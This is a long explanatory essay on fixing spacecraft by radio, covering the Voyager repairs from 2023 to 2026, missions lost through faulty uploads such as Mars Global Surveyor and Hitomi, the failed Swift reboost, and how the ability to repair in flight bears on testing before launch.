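| Flight data | Collects measurements and packages them for transmission | 8,192 words of 16 bits |

Each Voyager's three main computers together hold about 35 kilobytes, enough for roughly 6,000 words of plain English. Each computer has a spare. According to EEJournal's *JPL Software Update Rescues Failing Voyager 1 Spacecraft* (2024), the command and attitude computers reused older NASA designs with plated-wire memory, which stores bits magnetically. The flight data computer needed faster memory, so its designers used early memory chips made by RCA.

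RCA reported in 1982 that only two of the 10,346 RCA chips of all kinds aboard the two Voyagers had failed in their first 52 months in space. But the memory of Voyager 1's spare flight data computer failed on 6 October 1981, four years after launch. Since then, Voyager 1 has had no backup for the computer that handles all the data it sends home.

### One failed chip and 256 lost words

On 14 November 2023, Voyager 1 stopped sending readable data. It still received commands and otherwise seemed to work normally. The unit that puts data onto the radio signal was transmitting a repeating pattern of ones and zeros, so either that unit had failed or the flight data computer was sending it bad data. The team thought the computer was the more likely cause.

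On 1 March 2024 engineers sent a "poke", a command that reset the flight data computer's program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction. Two days later, part of the signal looked different from the rest. It was not in the normal format, but an engineer with the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large antennas, decoded it and found a readout of the computer's entire memory. NASA (2024) describes the poke as a request for this readout, but the result sounds more surprising in EEJournal's account, because the team had to work out what it had received.

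The readout showed that about 3% of the memory was corrupt. JPL's engineers traced the damage to a single chip, which stored only 256 bits. The computer spread each 16-bit word across 16 chips, with one bit on each, so the dead chip took one bit from each of 256 words. A wrong bit can turn an instruction into a different one, which made all 256 words useless for storing code:

256 / 8,192 = 3.1%

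NASA could not tell whether a high-energy particle had hit the chip or the chip had worn out after 46 years. Either way, the engineers had to move the lost code to working memory. No free space was large enough to hold it all, so they split it into pieces.

The example below shows what this involves. Suppose a damaged routine occupied words 2000 to 2255 and the only free gaps were 120, 90 and 60 words long. (The addresses are only an illustration.)

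| Original words | New location | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2118 | 500–618 | 619: jump to 3100 |
| 2119–2207 | 3100–3188 | 3189: jump to 6400 |
| 2208–2255 | 6400–6447 | None, because the routine ends here |

Each jump instruction takes up a word, so the routine now needs 258 words instead of 256. Code that called the routine at word 2000 must now call word 500, and an instruction inside the routine that jumped back to word 2010 must now jump to 510. A single missed address would send the program into the dead chip or into unrelated code.

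JPL's engineers did this work by hand. Jeff Mellstrom, a chief engineer at JPL, told EEJournal that the computer's assembly language (the notation for its individual instructions) was documented, but the development tools, hardware testbeds and software emulators no longer existed. The team chose not to write a detailed simulation of the processor because it wanted to finish the repair quickly. "Verification of the code was by inspection only," he said.

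Engineers tried their patches for Pathfinder and Spirit on a testbed first. The Voyager team could more easily justify skipping that step because the computer was already producing nothing useful and the separate command computer still worked. If the patch had been faulty, the team could probably have sent another.

The engineers began with the code that packages engineering data, so that they could check the craft's health, and sent it on 18 April. A signal took 22.5 hours to travel each way, or 45 hours for the round trip. On 20 April they received readable engineering data for the first time in five months. (EEJournal dates this to 22 April, and one passage gives the round trip as nearly four days instead of 45 hours.) The team then moved the remaining code in the same way, and Voyager 1 was back to normal science operations by June.

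### A mistaken command to Voyager 2

Four months before the chip fault, the team had accidentally cut off contact with Voyager 2. On 21 July 2023, a series of planned commands turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth. The craft was about 19.9 billion kilometres away, so a correction would take 18.5 hours to arrive, and the craft might not be able to receive it.

Whether it could depended on the width of the antenna's beam, which is roughly

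70 × λ / D degrees

where λ is the radio wavelength and D is the diameter of the dish. Voyager's dish is 3.7 metres across. It sends data at a wavelength of about 3.6 centimetres and receives commands at about 14 centimetres:

- Sending: 70 × 0.036 / 3.7 = 0.7 degrees
- Receiving: 70 × 0.14 / 3.7 = 2.6 degrees

The data beam reaches about 0.35 degrees either side of its centre, and the command beam about 1.3 degrees. At two degrees off centre, Earth was far outside the data beam but much closer to the edge of the command beam, so an unusually strong signal might still get through.

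On 1 August the Deep Space Network picked up a faint carrier tone, which showed that the craft was still transmitting. Controllers then used the most powerful transmitter at the Canberra station to send what NASA called a "shout", a command to turn its antenna back towards Earth. Thirty-seven hours later, on 4 August, data began to arrive again.

Mistaken commands have destroyed other spacecraft, but Voyager 2 was programmed to reset its orientation several times a year, and the next reset was due on 15 October. If the shout had failed, the team would probably have lost about ten more weeks of data and then regained contact.

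### Thrusters written off in 2004

In 2025 engineers took a risk with Voyager 1 to regain a spare set of roll thrusters. Both Voyagers use small thrusters to keep their antennas aimed at Earth and others to control roll, the craft's rotation about the line to Earth. Rolling does not turn the antenna away, but it can move a guide star out of view of the star tracker, the sensor the craft uses to orient itself.

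Voyager 1's main roll thrusters stopped working in 2004, when two small heaters inside them lost power. Engineers concluded that the heaters probably could not be repaired and switched to the backup set. By 2025 residue was clogging the fuel tubes of the thrusters in use, and JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Revives Backup Thrusters Before Command Pause* (2025) warned that these thrusters could fail as early as that autumn. A third set, which engineers had revived in 2018 and 2019, could not control roll.

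The team therefore went back to the 2004 diagnosis. One engineer suggested that the heaters might not be broken. A disturbance in the circuits that controlled their power could have left a switch in the wrong position, in which case a command could move it back.

The team had to turn on the old thrusters before it tried to restart their heaters. If the star tracker drifted too far from its guide star in the meantime, the software would fire the thrusters automatically, and firing them cold could cause a small explosion. The engineers reduced this risk by first aiming the star tracker as precisely as they could.

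They also had a deadline, because the only antenna with enough power to send commands to the Voyagers, the 70-metre dish at Canberra, was due to close for upgrades on 4 May 2025. It would stay mostly out of use until February 2026, with short periods of operation in August and December. The clogged thrusters might have failed by August.

The team watched the results of the test on 20 March. The signal had taken more than 23 hours to reach Earth, so they would have learned of any failure almost a day after it happened. Within 20 minutes the heaters' temperature rose sharply, and the thrusters were usable again.

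Todd Barber, who leads the mission's propulsion work, still called the earlier diagnosis "a legitimate conclusion". Voyager 1 had a good backup in 2004, and Kareem Badaruddin, the current mission manager, doubts that the team expected it to last another 20 years. Testing a doubtful diagnosis would have put a healthy spacecraft at risk to recover a spare that the team probably didn't expect to need.

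### Two-day replies, old documents and retired staff

The signal delay accounts for little of the time a Voyager repair takes. In 2023–24 Voyager 1's data were unreadable for 158 days, long enough for a signal to make 84 round trips of 45 hours each. The poke and the first patch needed one round trip each. The team must have spent most of the remaining time working out what to send and whether it was safe. Antenna time also affects how long a repair takes. Suzanne Dodd, the project manager, says in NASA (2026) that the team listens to Voyager 1 every day but sends commands weekly.

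The signal delay prevents engineers from correcting a mistake as it happens. If a command put Voyager 1 in danger today, they would learn of it 24 hours later, and their correction would take another 24 hours to arrive. The craft would have to survive those two days on its own, so engineers must consider beforehand what each command could do if their theory of the fault is wrong.

The mission's age makes that harder to judge. An engineer who was 30 when the Voyagers launched turned 79 in 2026, and most of the people who designed the craft retired long ago. Even Edward Stone, the project scientist, retired after 50 years in the job. His successors work from the original documents, which can list every instruction in a computer without explaining why the programmers arranged the code as they did. The documents also cover the mission that the designers expected. Nobody in the 1970s thought the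 fuel lines might freeze, so the coldest parts of the lines have no sensors.

Bartels (2026), in *NASA's Voyager 2 survives daring 'big bang' maneuver*, reports that the only models on which engineers can test the effects of a command date from about 25 years after launch. These models did not include a simulation detailed enough to run the code that JPL moved in 2024. Badaruddin told Bartels that the team now has to question every process and command, because it can no longer rely on how things "were always done".

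### Shutting down instruments as power falls

Engineers could hope to correct or avoid the causes of the faults described so far, but they cannot stop the Voyagers' power from falling. Each craft runs on generators that turn heat from decaying plutonium into electricity, and its supply drops by about 4 watts a year. To stay within that supply, engineers switch off instruments that still work.

Instrument shutdowns are planned, unlike the loss of a chip or a heater. Each Voyager started with ten instruments, and NASA turned some off after the last planetary encounters. Voyager 1 still had four in use in 2024. The team has since turned off two of those, most recently on 17 April 2026, according to NASA's *Voyager Program*. By November, Voyager 1 had two left, a magnetometer and a plasma wave detector, and Voyager 2 had three.

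Switching off equipment also removes a source of heat. If the fuel lines to the thrusters froze, the craft could no longer aim its antenna at Earth, and engineers would lose contact with it. "At this point, almost everything functions as a heater," Badaruddin told Bartels. An instrument or tape recorder that seems useless may be keeping something else warm.

### The power swap of 2026

In 2026 engineers found a way to save power without shutting down another instrument. On each craft they turned off an old tape recorder and two heaters, and turned on two other heaters and a piece of propulsion equipment that together used less power. They nicknamed the procedure the "Big Bang" because all the changes on a craft had to happen together. If they had turned the old devices off first, something might have frozen, and turning the new ones on first would have taken power that the craft could hardly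 spare.

The team planned the swap during the months when the Canberra antenna was out of use. NASA tried it first on Voyager 2 because it had slightly more power to spare and was closer to Earth. In May and June, engineers tested whether the craft had enough power and would stay warm enough, and in July they made the swap. They repeated the tests on Voyager 1 and made the same change in early September, about six weeks after Voyager 2. Having two craft of the same design partly made up for the missing testbed, although Voyager 2 was irreplaceable.

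Bartels gives the saving as nearly 10 watts "per year", but it must be 10 watts in total. At a loss of 4 watts a year, that is worth

10 / 4 = 2.5 years

which agrees with Badaruddin's estimate, in Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA Completes Daring ‘Big Bang’ Fix on the Voyager 2 Probe*, of "two years or more". He said that the work had taken a year and involved almost the whole team.

Officially, NASA is more cautious, expecting both craft to keep their present instruments until at least the 50th anniversaries of their launches, in the summer of 2027. Yet JPL says that without the swap, Voyager 1 would have had to give up another instrument as early as that summer, so the forecast is best read as a minimum. NASA had also hoped that the power saved might let it turn Voyager 1's low-energy particle detector back on, but by November the craft was still running only two instruments.

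### A silence in October 2026

On 18 October 2026 the Deep Space Network listened for Voyager 1 at a scheduled time and detected nothing. It tried again 24 hours later and still detected nothing. On 20 October the signal returned before the team had sent any commands to deal with the problem.

Engineers found that one group of thrusters had gone offline and its backups had turned on. Voyager 1's fault protection switches to the backups automatically when the computers detect trouble with the active thrusters, then puts the craft into safe mode. At the end of October, JPL was still investigating the cause, and Badaruddin said the team had never seen the craft do this before.

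At that distance, the onboard response was almost certain to act before controllers could. The signal that reached Earth on 20 October had left Voyager 1 on the 19th. A command sent as soon as the antennas missed the first signal would have reached the spacecraft at about the time it sent that later signal, when it was already restoring contact by itself.

### Missing data in November 2026

On 14 November Voyager 1 stopped sending science and engineering data again, although the Canberra antenna still received a strong carrier signal. Dodd, quoted in Jagran Josh's *Voyager 1 Stops Sending Science Data* (2026), said "we currently don't have a frame sync". A frame sync is a fixed pattern that marks the start of each block of data. Without it, the ground station cannot tell where one measurement ends and the next begins.

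The carrier's arrival means that the transmitter works and the antenna is pointing at Earth, so the attitude control computer is probably working. TecnoAndroid's *Voyager 1 smette di inviare dati a un giorno luce dalla Terra*, an Italian report, says that the flight data computer, which lost a chip in 2023, is suspected, though NASA has not confirmed this. Engineers are also considering a link with the October silence.

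Four days after the data stopped, Voyager 1 became the first spacecraft to reach one light-day from Earth. NASA confirmed this without the missing data, using the carrier signal and calculations of the craft's path.

If another memory chip has failed, the engineers can try the method that worked in 2024, when they used a poke command to get a memory readout, then split up the affected code and moved it. But the code they moved then already fills some of the free space, and the computer still has no working spare. Moving code might not get around a fault elsewhere in the computer.

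On 27 November NASA said its team was still working to diagnose the problem, and noted that the similar fault of November 2023 had taken until the following June to fix. *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026) reported no further progress on 2 December.

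## When does a repair fail or destroy the spacecraft?

Commands and patches like those that saved Spirit and Voyager 1 can also destroy a spacecraft. Between 1982 and 2016, controllers ended at least four missions by sending changes to spacecraft that were still working. Repairs can fail without doing harm, as an attempt to lift a telescope did in 2026.

### One overwritten memory and one missing character

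Viking 1 landed on Mars in July 1976 for a mission of about 90 days and was still working in November 1982. Its batteries were losing capacity, so controllers sent new instructions for charging them. The instructions overwrote data that the lander used to point its antenna at Earth, and contact ended. For months the team sent commands based on guesses about where the antenna was pointing, but they never regained contact. Controllers had not checked the addresses of the new instructions against a map of the memory already in use.

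Controllers lost the Soviet probe Phobos 1 on its way to Mars in 1988. In the usual account, someone left a single character out of a long series of commands at the end of August. A ground computer should have checked the commands before transmission, but it was out of order and a technician sent them anyway. The error started a routine left over from ground testing, which switched off the thrusters that controlled the craft's orientation. Its solar panels turned away from the Sun and its batteries ran down. Controllers discovered the loss when the probe missed its next contact on 2 September.

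The skipped check was the immediate cause, but the leftover routine made the typing error fatal. Engineers had reportedly kept the routine because removing it required replacing hardware.

### A harmless mismatch on Mars Global Surveyor

Mars Global Surveyor had orbited Mars for nine years when its controllers made an unnecessary correction. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), by an internal review board, traces the spacecraft's loss to September 2005, when controllers updated the same antenna setting on its two redundant control systems at different times and with slightly different precision. The difference was too small to matter, but after a full memory readout revealed it, the team sent a command in June 2006 to make the two copies match.

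The command went to the wrong memory addresses and damaged two other settings. One limited how far the solar panels could turn. The other aimed the main antenna at Earth in contingency mode, the craft's form of safe mode. Nothing happened for five months. Then, on 2 November, controllers ordered a routine adjustment of the panels:

1. With the limit gone, a panel's motor drove it against a mechanical stop.
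2. Fault protection treated the panel as stuck and put the craft into contingency mode.
3. In that mode the craft turned to an angle that left one battery in direct sunlight, and the battery overheated.
4. The power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging that battery.
5. The other battery could not carry the whole load, and both were flat within about 12 hours.

The second damaged setting pointed the antenna away from Earth, so controllers could not see any of this. In the last contact, which lasted 13 minutes, the craft had reported alarms but appeared to have stabilised. Two hours later the main receivers detected nothing. Radio science equipment recorded a weak signal within hours of the fault, but the team did not find the recording until the following week.

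The board concluded that the team had followed its procedures, but that these were "inadequate to catch the errors". NASA's *Report Reveals Likely Causes of Mars Spacecraft Loss* says the board was preparing to recommend a more thorough review of every non-routine change to stored data before transmission, and a check of contingency modes for overheating. A second memory readout would probably also have caught the errors, since the first had exposed a much smaller discrepancy and the team had five months to make another. By 2006 NASA had reduced the mission's budget and staff. The board found no direct evidence that this caused the loss, but thought such cuts could increase risk.

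### Minus signs on Hitomi

Japan's space agency, JAXA, launched the X-ray telescope Hitomi on 17 February 2016. It broke apart on 26 March, before regular observations had begun. Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* puts its cost at $273 million. According to JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), the break-up needed two separate faults, one in how the satellite measured its orientation and one in a patch.

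The software tracked orientation with motion sensors, whose readings drift, and used a star tracker to correct the drift. JAXA thinks that after a turn to a new target, the tracker briefly lost its stars while the software was recalculating the correction. This left a false rotation reading of 21.7 degrees an hour. The reaction wheels acted to cancel that rotation, which set the satellite turning. When the tracker recovered, its readings differed from the software's estimate by more than one degree, and JAXA had set the software to ignore readings that far off.

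A Sun sensor could have exposed the mistake, but JAXA had left it out of the check for a wrong orientation. Its accurate field of view was narrower than the range of normal observing angles, so using it might have interrupted observations needlessly. JAXA later concluded that the project had set detailed requirements for good observing conditions but few for safety.

After about six hours, the wheels had stored almost as much momentum as they could. Soon after the last contact ended at 10:04 Japanese time, the satellite switched to a safe mode that used thrusters to stop its rotation. The thruster settings were wrong, so the thrusters made it spin faster.

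Controllers had uploaded the settings on 28 February, after Hitomi extended a long arm carrying some of its instruments. Extending the arm changed the satellite's balance, so JAXA decided to update the thruster settings using measured performance. One software tool calculated them as a table of numbers, some negative. An operator had to type these into a second tool, which required every number to be positive. The operator worked for a support company and was doing this job for the first time. The tools had no manual, and the operator, not knowing the numbers had to be positive, kept the minus signs.

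JAXA illustrates the effect with a simplified example in which the computer commands four thrusters to produce a push of 100 units in the negative direction around one axis. The computer calculates a firing time for each thruster, then subtracts the smallest of the four times from all of them to save fuel.

| Thruster | Correct time | After subtracting 0 | Time with wrong signs | After subtracting −100 |
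|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | −100 | 0 |

Thrusters 2 and 4 push in the negative direction, and 1 and 3 in the positive. Because the signs were wrong, the computer got a positive push when it commanded a negative one. A satellite already spinning in the positive direction would spin ever faster. JAXA calculated that the solar panels would snap off at their bases at about 150 degrees a second, or 25 turns a minute, and estimated that the satellite broke apart at about 10:37.

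An available simulator could have shown the error. One operator verbally asked another to run it but did not explain that the new settings needed checking, and nobody verified them. JAXA ordered the upload without confirming that the check had been done. The plans the teams wrote before launch did not include the operation.

On both Hitomi and Mars Global Surveyor, the bad settings did their worst damage when the craft entered its emergency mode. Normal operation rarely tests settings that a craft uses only in an emergency, so a mistake in them can stay hidden until the craft depends on them.

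### The attempt to lift Swift

The Neil Gehrels Swift Observatory, a NASA telescope launched in 2004 to study gamma-ray bursts (brief, extremely powerful explosions in distant space), had no engine to raise its orbit. Strong solar activity was making the orbit decay faster than expected, and NASA predicted that the telescope would re-enter the atmosphere by the end of 2026. On 25 September 2025, NASA gave the Arizona company Katalyst Space a $30 million contract to raise its orbit.

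Katalyst's craft, LINK, was to fly alongside Swift, grip it with at least one of three robotic arms and spend two to three months lifting it to 600 kilometres, according to *Katalyst’s LINK On Its Way to Reboost Swift*. Swift had no fittings for a robot to hold. It was also sinking, and NASA expected it to reach 300 kilometres in October. Below that height, a lift probably wouldn't work.

Swift's controllers at Penn State University gained time for the rescue by pointing the spacecraft in directions that reduced air resistance. In December 2025 they began replacing about a quarter of its targets with these directions, and by February they had replaced them all. They could not always use the position with the least air resistance, because it exposed the telescopes to particles from the atmosphere. Because of the rescue, Swift made no pointed science observations from mid-February to late August.

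LINK launched on 3 July 2026. About a week later, a power switch for one of its reaction wheels failed. Katalyst changed the craft's software and procedures to prevent a repeat, but then a thruster valve stopped responding and LINK began to spin. Katalyst's Kieran Wilson told a National Academies committee that another power switch failed as a result (Smith, 2026, *Swift Rescue Mission May Not Have Succeeded, But No Regrets*). New Atlas' *NASA abandons orbit-boost attempt to rescue Swift space telescope* (2026) reports that overheating electronics also contributed to the wheel failures.

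By late July, LINK had been tumbling for 72 hours with two of its three wheels not working, according to *Swift Reboost Mission Encounters Setback*. Engineers planned to steady it with its electric thrusters, and in August they sent new control software. KSL's *Rescue mission for aging NASA space telescope fails* reports that the software slowed the spin but didn't stop it. On 19 August, NASA and Katalyst gave up on the capture.

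LINK tested its arms and electric thrusters before it burned up on 25 September. Discover's *NASA's Swift Observatory is Headed for a Fiery Re-Entry* (2026) says that LINK still managed a rendezvous with Swift, but Wilson, the better source, says the loss of the wheels prevented one.

On 26 August, Swift's controllers switched two of its telescopes back on. The spacecraft made its last observation on 20 October and re-entered over North Sumatra on 4 November (Smith, *Farewell Swift*, 2026). NASA had estimated the chance of debris hurting anyone at about 1 in 2,100 (Xinhua, *NASA's Swift Observatory to re-enter Earth's atmosphere*, 2026).

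NASA lists several lessons. When a physical deadline sets the schedule, managers can approve a mission much faster if they agree on milestones and accept the risk from the start. The pointing method that slowed Swift's fall could help other satellites. Katalyst also showed that a company could build and launch such a craft in less than a year.

These are mostly lessons about the risks of moving quickly. Longer tests in vacuum chambers, which engineers use to look for overheating, might have found LINK's weak switches, but a long delay would have left nothing to rescue. The gamble was still reasonable. The attempt cost $30 million, so if a successful lift was worth V million dollars, the chance of success had to exceed 30 / V. KSL values Swift at $500 million, which gives 6%, but V should be the value of the extra years of science. If that was only $100 million, the chance had to be at least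 30%. Swift would certainly have been lost without an attempt, whereas a botched visit to Hubble could deprive astronomers of years of observations.

### Four ways to lose the chance of repair

A repair by radio needs time, a command path, telemetry and some spare capacity, and losing any one of them can end a mission.

Controllers run out of time most obviously during a landing. Hitomi broke up half an hour after entering safe mode, when the next contact was six hours away. Controllers had 27 days before that to correct the thruster settings, but nobody knew they were wrong. Three short contacts that morning showed that the spacecraft's orientation was abnormal, but did not reveal the error in the settings.

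A spacecraft that can't receive commands has to recover by itself. Viking 1 and Phobos 1 never recovered. Voyager 2, which controllers accidentally turned away from Earth in 2023, would have turned back at its next scheduled reset even if their emergency command had failed.

Mars Global Surveyor's controllers lost telemetry first. They repeatedly sent commands afterward, but they did not know that a battery was overheating in the Sun, so they had no particular reason to order a turn. Even if they had guessed correctly, the command might not have reached the spacecraft.

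LINK's controllers had contact most of the time and knew much of what was wrong, but they had too little left to work with: one reaction wheel, faulty thrusters and, by the end, little fuel. Kepler also lost two reaction wheels, but it had started with four and could wait in a stable state for years, whereas LINK's target was losing altitude.

As a rough model, if each of the four conditions has a 90% chance of holding after a fault, the chance that all of them hold is

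0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66

This assumes that they fail independently, which they often don't. A flat battery removes all four together.

### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted long enough to be counted. The usual example is the statistician Abraham Wald's Second World War study of damage to bombers that had returned from missions. The holes showed where a bomber could be hit and still get home, so he advised putting armour where the returning bombers had few holes.

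Published accounts of spacecraft repairs are prone to survivorship bias, because engineers who save a craft have the data, a working mission and a good reason to write a paper. Suppose that 100 craft develop serious faults and controllers save 40. If engineers publish detailed accounts of 36 recoveries but only 15 of the 60 losses, the success rate among published cases will be 71% (36 of 51), when the true rate is 40%.

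The quality of the evidence also differs. Spirit's engineers corrected their early timeline from data recorded on the rover. JAXA could not play back Hitomi's recorder and had to reconstruct the crucial hours from short contacts and simulations. NASA's board could give only a "likely" cause for the loss of Mars Global Surveyor. If a craft goes silent without warning, investigators may not be able to identify even a likely cause.

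This can distort the lessons as well as the success rate. Safe mode can harm a spacecraft if its settings are wrong. It turned Mars Global Surveyor's battery towards the Sun and fired Hitomi's thrusters the wrong way. Someone who read only about the rescues, where the settings were correct, would overlook this and conclude that more safe mode is always better.

The published record also underrepresents successful routine updates, which are even less likely than losses to produce a paper. Controllers had been changing settings on Mars Global Surveyor for years before the fatal command. Four disasters therefore show how an upload can destroy a spacecraft, but estimating how often this happens would also require a count of the uploads that caused no trouble.

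## Did the ability to repair in flight weaken testing before launch?

The ability to repair in flight may weaken testing before launch. Engineers who expect to send patches have less reason to chase a rare fault, and managers short of time can postpone work until after launch. But repair also depends on testing. A patch can save a craft only if its receiver, safe mode and spare computer work, so a project has to pay for those systems and test them on the ground.

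Both can be true of the same spacecraft, since a project may neglect one part and test another with great care.

### An illustrative model

The model below uses invented numbers. Suppose that the chance of a serious fault escaping into flight after t weeks of testing is

p0 × exp(−kt)

Here p0 is the chance with no testing, and k sets how quickly tests find faults. Each week removes the same share of the remaining risk, so the early weeks achieve the most. Let c be the cost of a week of testing, L the cost of losing the mission and r the chance of recovering from the fault. The total expected cost is

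c × t + p0 × exp(−kt) × L × (1 − r)

A project should stop testing when another week would cost as much as the loss it prevents. Setting the two equal gives the best length of testing:

t = ln(p0 × k × L × (1 − r) / c) / k

This example uses p0 = 0.5, k = 0.1, L = 300 and c = 1, so losing the mission costs as much as 300 weeks of testing. The last column shows a project that plans for a 60% chance of recovery when the true chance is 20%.

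| | No repair | Repair works 60% of the time | Project expects 60%, gets 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks of testing | 27 | 18 | 18 |
| Chance that a fault escapes | 3.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Chance of losing the mission | 1 in 30 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 15 |
| Total expected cost | 37.1 | 27.9 | 37.9 |

The first two columns support the view that repair weakens testing. The project drops nine weeks of tests, lets more than twice as many faults through and is no safer than before. The choice is still sensible, because the project saves a quarter of the total cost. The chance of loss doesn't change because at the best t it equals c / (kL), which does not contain r.

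If the project is too optimistic about repair, its chance of loss doubles, and it ends up slightly worse off than a project that knew it could repair nothing. Published accounts can easily create this optimism because they favour successful rescues.

But the model so far treats recovery as free. Suppose instead that it takes s weeks of work on safe modes, testbeds and rehearsals, and that

r = 0.8 × (1 − exp(−0.2s))

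The ceiling of 0.8 allows for faults that nobody could repair. The shortest plan then takes 25 weeks, with about 7 spent on recovery, which makes r 0.6, and 18 spent looking for faults. A project with no repair takes 27 weeks. Recovery work uses up most of the time saved on looking for faults, as the second view would predict.

Faults are also easier to recover from at some points in a mission than at others. NASA (2022) training slides on software failures describe ascent, rendezvous and entry as the riskiest times, because a fault can become critical within moments. In quiet periods, controllers may be able to upload software or restart the computer. With the numbers above, landing software should get 27 weeks of testing and software for quiet periods 18. A project that divides its testing this way tests some software less because it can be repaired in flight, but that is not necessarily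 careless.

The single escape curve is the model's weakest assumption, because the faults that survive testing may differ from those found during testing. *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,128 defects that had escaped testing in open-source software with the same number caught before release. The escaped defects clustered in older code that programmers had changed often. In C and C++ programs, they also took longer to fix and needed more complex changes. The study did not cover spacecraft software, but if the same holds there, a team that judges its chance of a successful repair from the bugs it fixed in the laboratory will be too confident.

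More testing cannot remove every fault either. *Software Safety*, a set of slides by JPL software specialist Holzmann, puts the defects left after testing at 1 to 10 per thousand lines of code for a good process and 0.1 to 1 for a great one. Even after a great process, half a million lines would still contain 50 to 500 defects, and although most would probably be harmless, nobody would know which ones.

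### Reasons for skipped tests

The investigations of the best-known faults suggest that expected repairs explain only some of the missing tests.

| Mission | What the team did not do | Main obstacle | Did it rely on repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | Find the cause of resets that it saw before landing | Time, and the priority of the landing software | Yes, on automatic recovery |
| Spirit | Create and delete thousands of files to test the file library | A three-year schedule, and no failed test to prompt it | No sign of this |
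| Galileo | Shake the antenna in a vacuum before opening it there | The team did not reproduce the whole sequence of wear | No sign of this |
| Huygens | Test the radio link with a realistic Doppler shift | A missing requirement and the cost of reopening the spacecraft | No sign of this |
| Hubble | Test the assembled optics, or follow up conflicting results | Cost, schedule and trust in one measuring device | In general planning, but not demonstrably for the mirror |

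Pathfinder is the clearest case of in-flight repair substituting for testing before launch. Reeves wrote that the lander's safeguards "allowed us to designate problems of this nature as lower priority". But the team had not neglected testing, since it had tested those safeguards and built in the diagnostic tools that later revealed the cause of the problem.

Hubble's early plans assumed that regular visits by astronauts would allow less design work and testing, which is good evidence that planners saw servicing as a substitute for some of that work. But this reliance on servicing does not explain why testing missed the flaw in the mirror. Astronauts could not replace the mirror, so a manager relying on servicing should have tested it more than the instruments.

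The Huygens project did almost the opposite of relying too much on repair, because it fixed the receiver's settings in hardware and so could not change them in flight to correct the fault that the skipped test would have found. Money and confidence in an inherited design explain both choices better than any plan to repair the receiver later.

These accounts could miss this effect, however. Investigators ask which test would have caught the fault, but they have less reason to ask whether someone felt able to skip it because the craft could be repaired in flight. A manager who thought so might never have written it down. The lack of evidence that this happened with Spirit, Galileo and Huygens is therefore weaker evidence than Reeves's direct statement about Pathfinder.

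### Software finished after launch

Missions to Mars can launch only about every 26 months, when the planets are suitably placed, and a project that misses its chance must wait for the next one. Software is one of the few parts a project can finish after launch. Pathfinder's team rewrote the landing software during the flight to Mars, Spirit received its surface software a month before landing, and Curiosity switched to its surface software after it landed in 2012.

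This was also normal practice on missions that did not go to Mars. Lutz and Mikulski (2004) report in *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations* that JPL's missions often received new software before a major manoeuvre, arrival at a planet or a period of observations. Teams tested each planned update thoroughly, but usually did at least some of the testing after launch.

Finishing software after launch does not always mean testing it less, because the team gains months to work and can use measurements from the real spacecraft instead of estimates. However, a team that falls behind during the cruise can postpone the surface software again, but the landing software has to be ready when the spacecraft reaches Mars.

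Updating software can also introduce faults. Lutz and Mikulski examined 199 critical anomalies from seven spacecraft, and 29% of them surfaced during system testing, mostly of updates. In 20 cases the trigger was a software configuration problem, such as a missing file or the wrong version. Finding such problems in tests suggests that testing continued after launch. On Spirit, though, files left over from an update contributed to the memory failure on Mars.

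Operators may not send updates even when they can. *An Empirical Security Analysis of Open-Source Software Used in Onboard Satellite Systems* (2026) describes updates to satellites in orbit as high-risk events, limited by intermittent contact, slow uplinks and strict schedules. Flaws present at launch can therefore last for years. After screening, 92 of the 126 software repositories in the study had at least one security finding.

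### What teams did about critical anomalies

Lutz and Mikulski classified 199 anomalies from seven spacecraft, which give a broader picture than the famous rescues. The craft were launched between 1989 and 1999 and included Galileo, Cassini and Mars Global Surveyor. Operators filed a report whenever a craft did something unexpected, and the study covered only the reports that the projects had rated most serious, up to August 2001.

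| What the team changed | Anomalies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures or documents | 61 | 31% |
| Ground software | 45 | 23% |
| Flight software | 44 | 22% |
| Something else, or nothing | 49 | 25% |

Patches to the craft were therefore a minority of the responses, and changes to how people operated it were more common. In one case, a team first changed a procedure to avoid the fault and later updated the software to handle it. The study could count only one of these as the response, so its categories understate how often teams used both.

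In 27 cases the team fixed nothing. Only five of these were on craft that failed before anyone could act. In another eight, the software had behaved correctly and the operators had misunderstood it. The reasons varied in the other 14.

Lutz and Mikulski's earlier paper, *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, covers 189 of the most serious anomalies on the same kinds of mission and breaks down the 44 that led to flight software changes.

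| Flight software response | Number |
|---|---|
| Correct the code | 15 |
| Add a new requirement | 11 |
| Correct the design | 9 |
| Repair a faulty earlier patch | 2 |
| Send an emergency command prepared in advance | 1 |
| Drop the planned fix because of cost and schedule | 1 |
| Unclassified | 5 |

Teams also worked around six flight software problems without changing the flight software. For four, they prevented a repeat by changing ground software, documents or procedures. For the other two, they prepared a way to recover if the problem returned.

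Lutz and Mikulski conclude that testing before launch "is doing a good job" of removing errors in requirements, since none of the 11 changes corrected a wrong requirement. Seven dealt with rare events that nobody had planned for, and four compensated for hardware. They found it hard to see how engineers could have foreseen these needs at a reasonable cost. When Deep Space 1, an experimental probe, lost its star tracker in November 1999, engineers sent it new software that made its camera do the same job. More software testing could not have prevented that hardware failure.

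But code and design errors account for 24 of the 44 changes, and at least some were ordinary mistakes that a more demanding test might have caught. The two faulty patches show that patches can also need fixing, although the study does not give the number that worked.

Testing removed many errors before launch. Integration and system tests found 87 safety-related software errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo, according to a 1993 study by Lutz, as summarised in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017). That is about 105 per craft, compared with about six critical anomalies per craft that led to flight software changes in the later study. The comparison is rough, because only Galileo appears in both groups and the studies defined serious errors differently.

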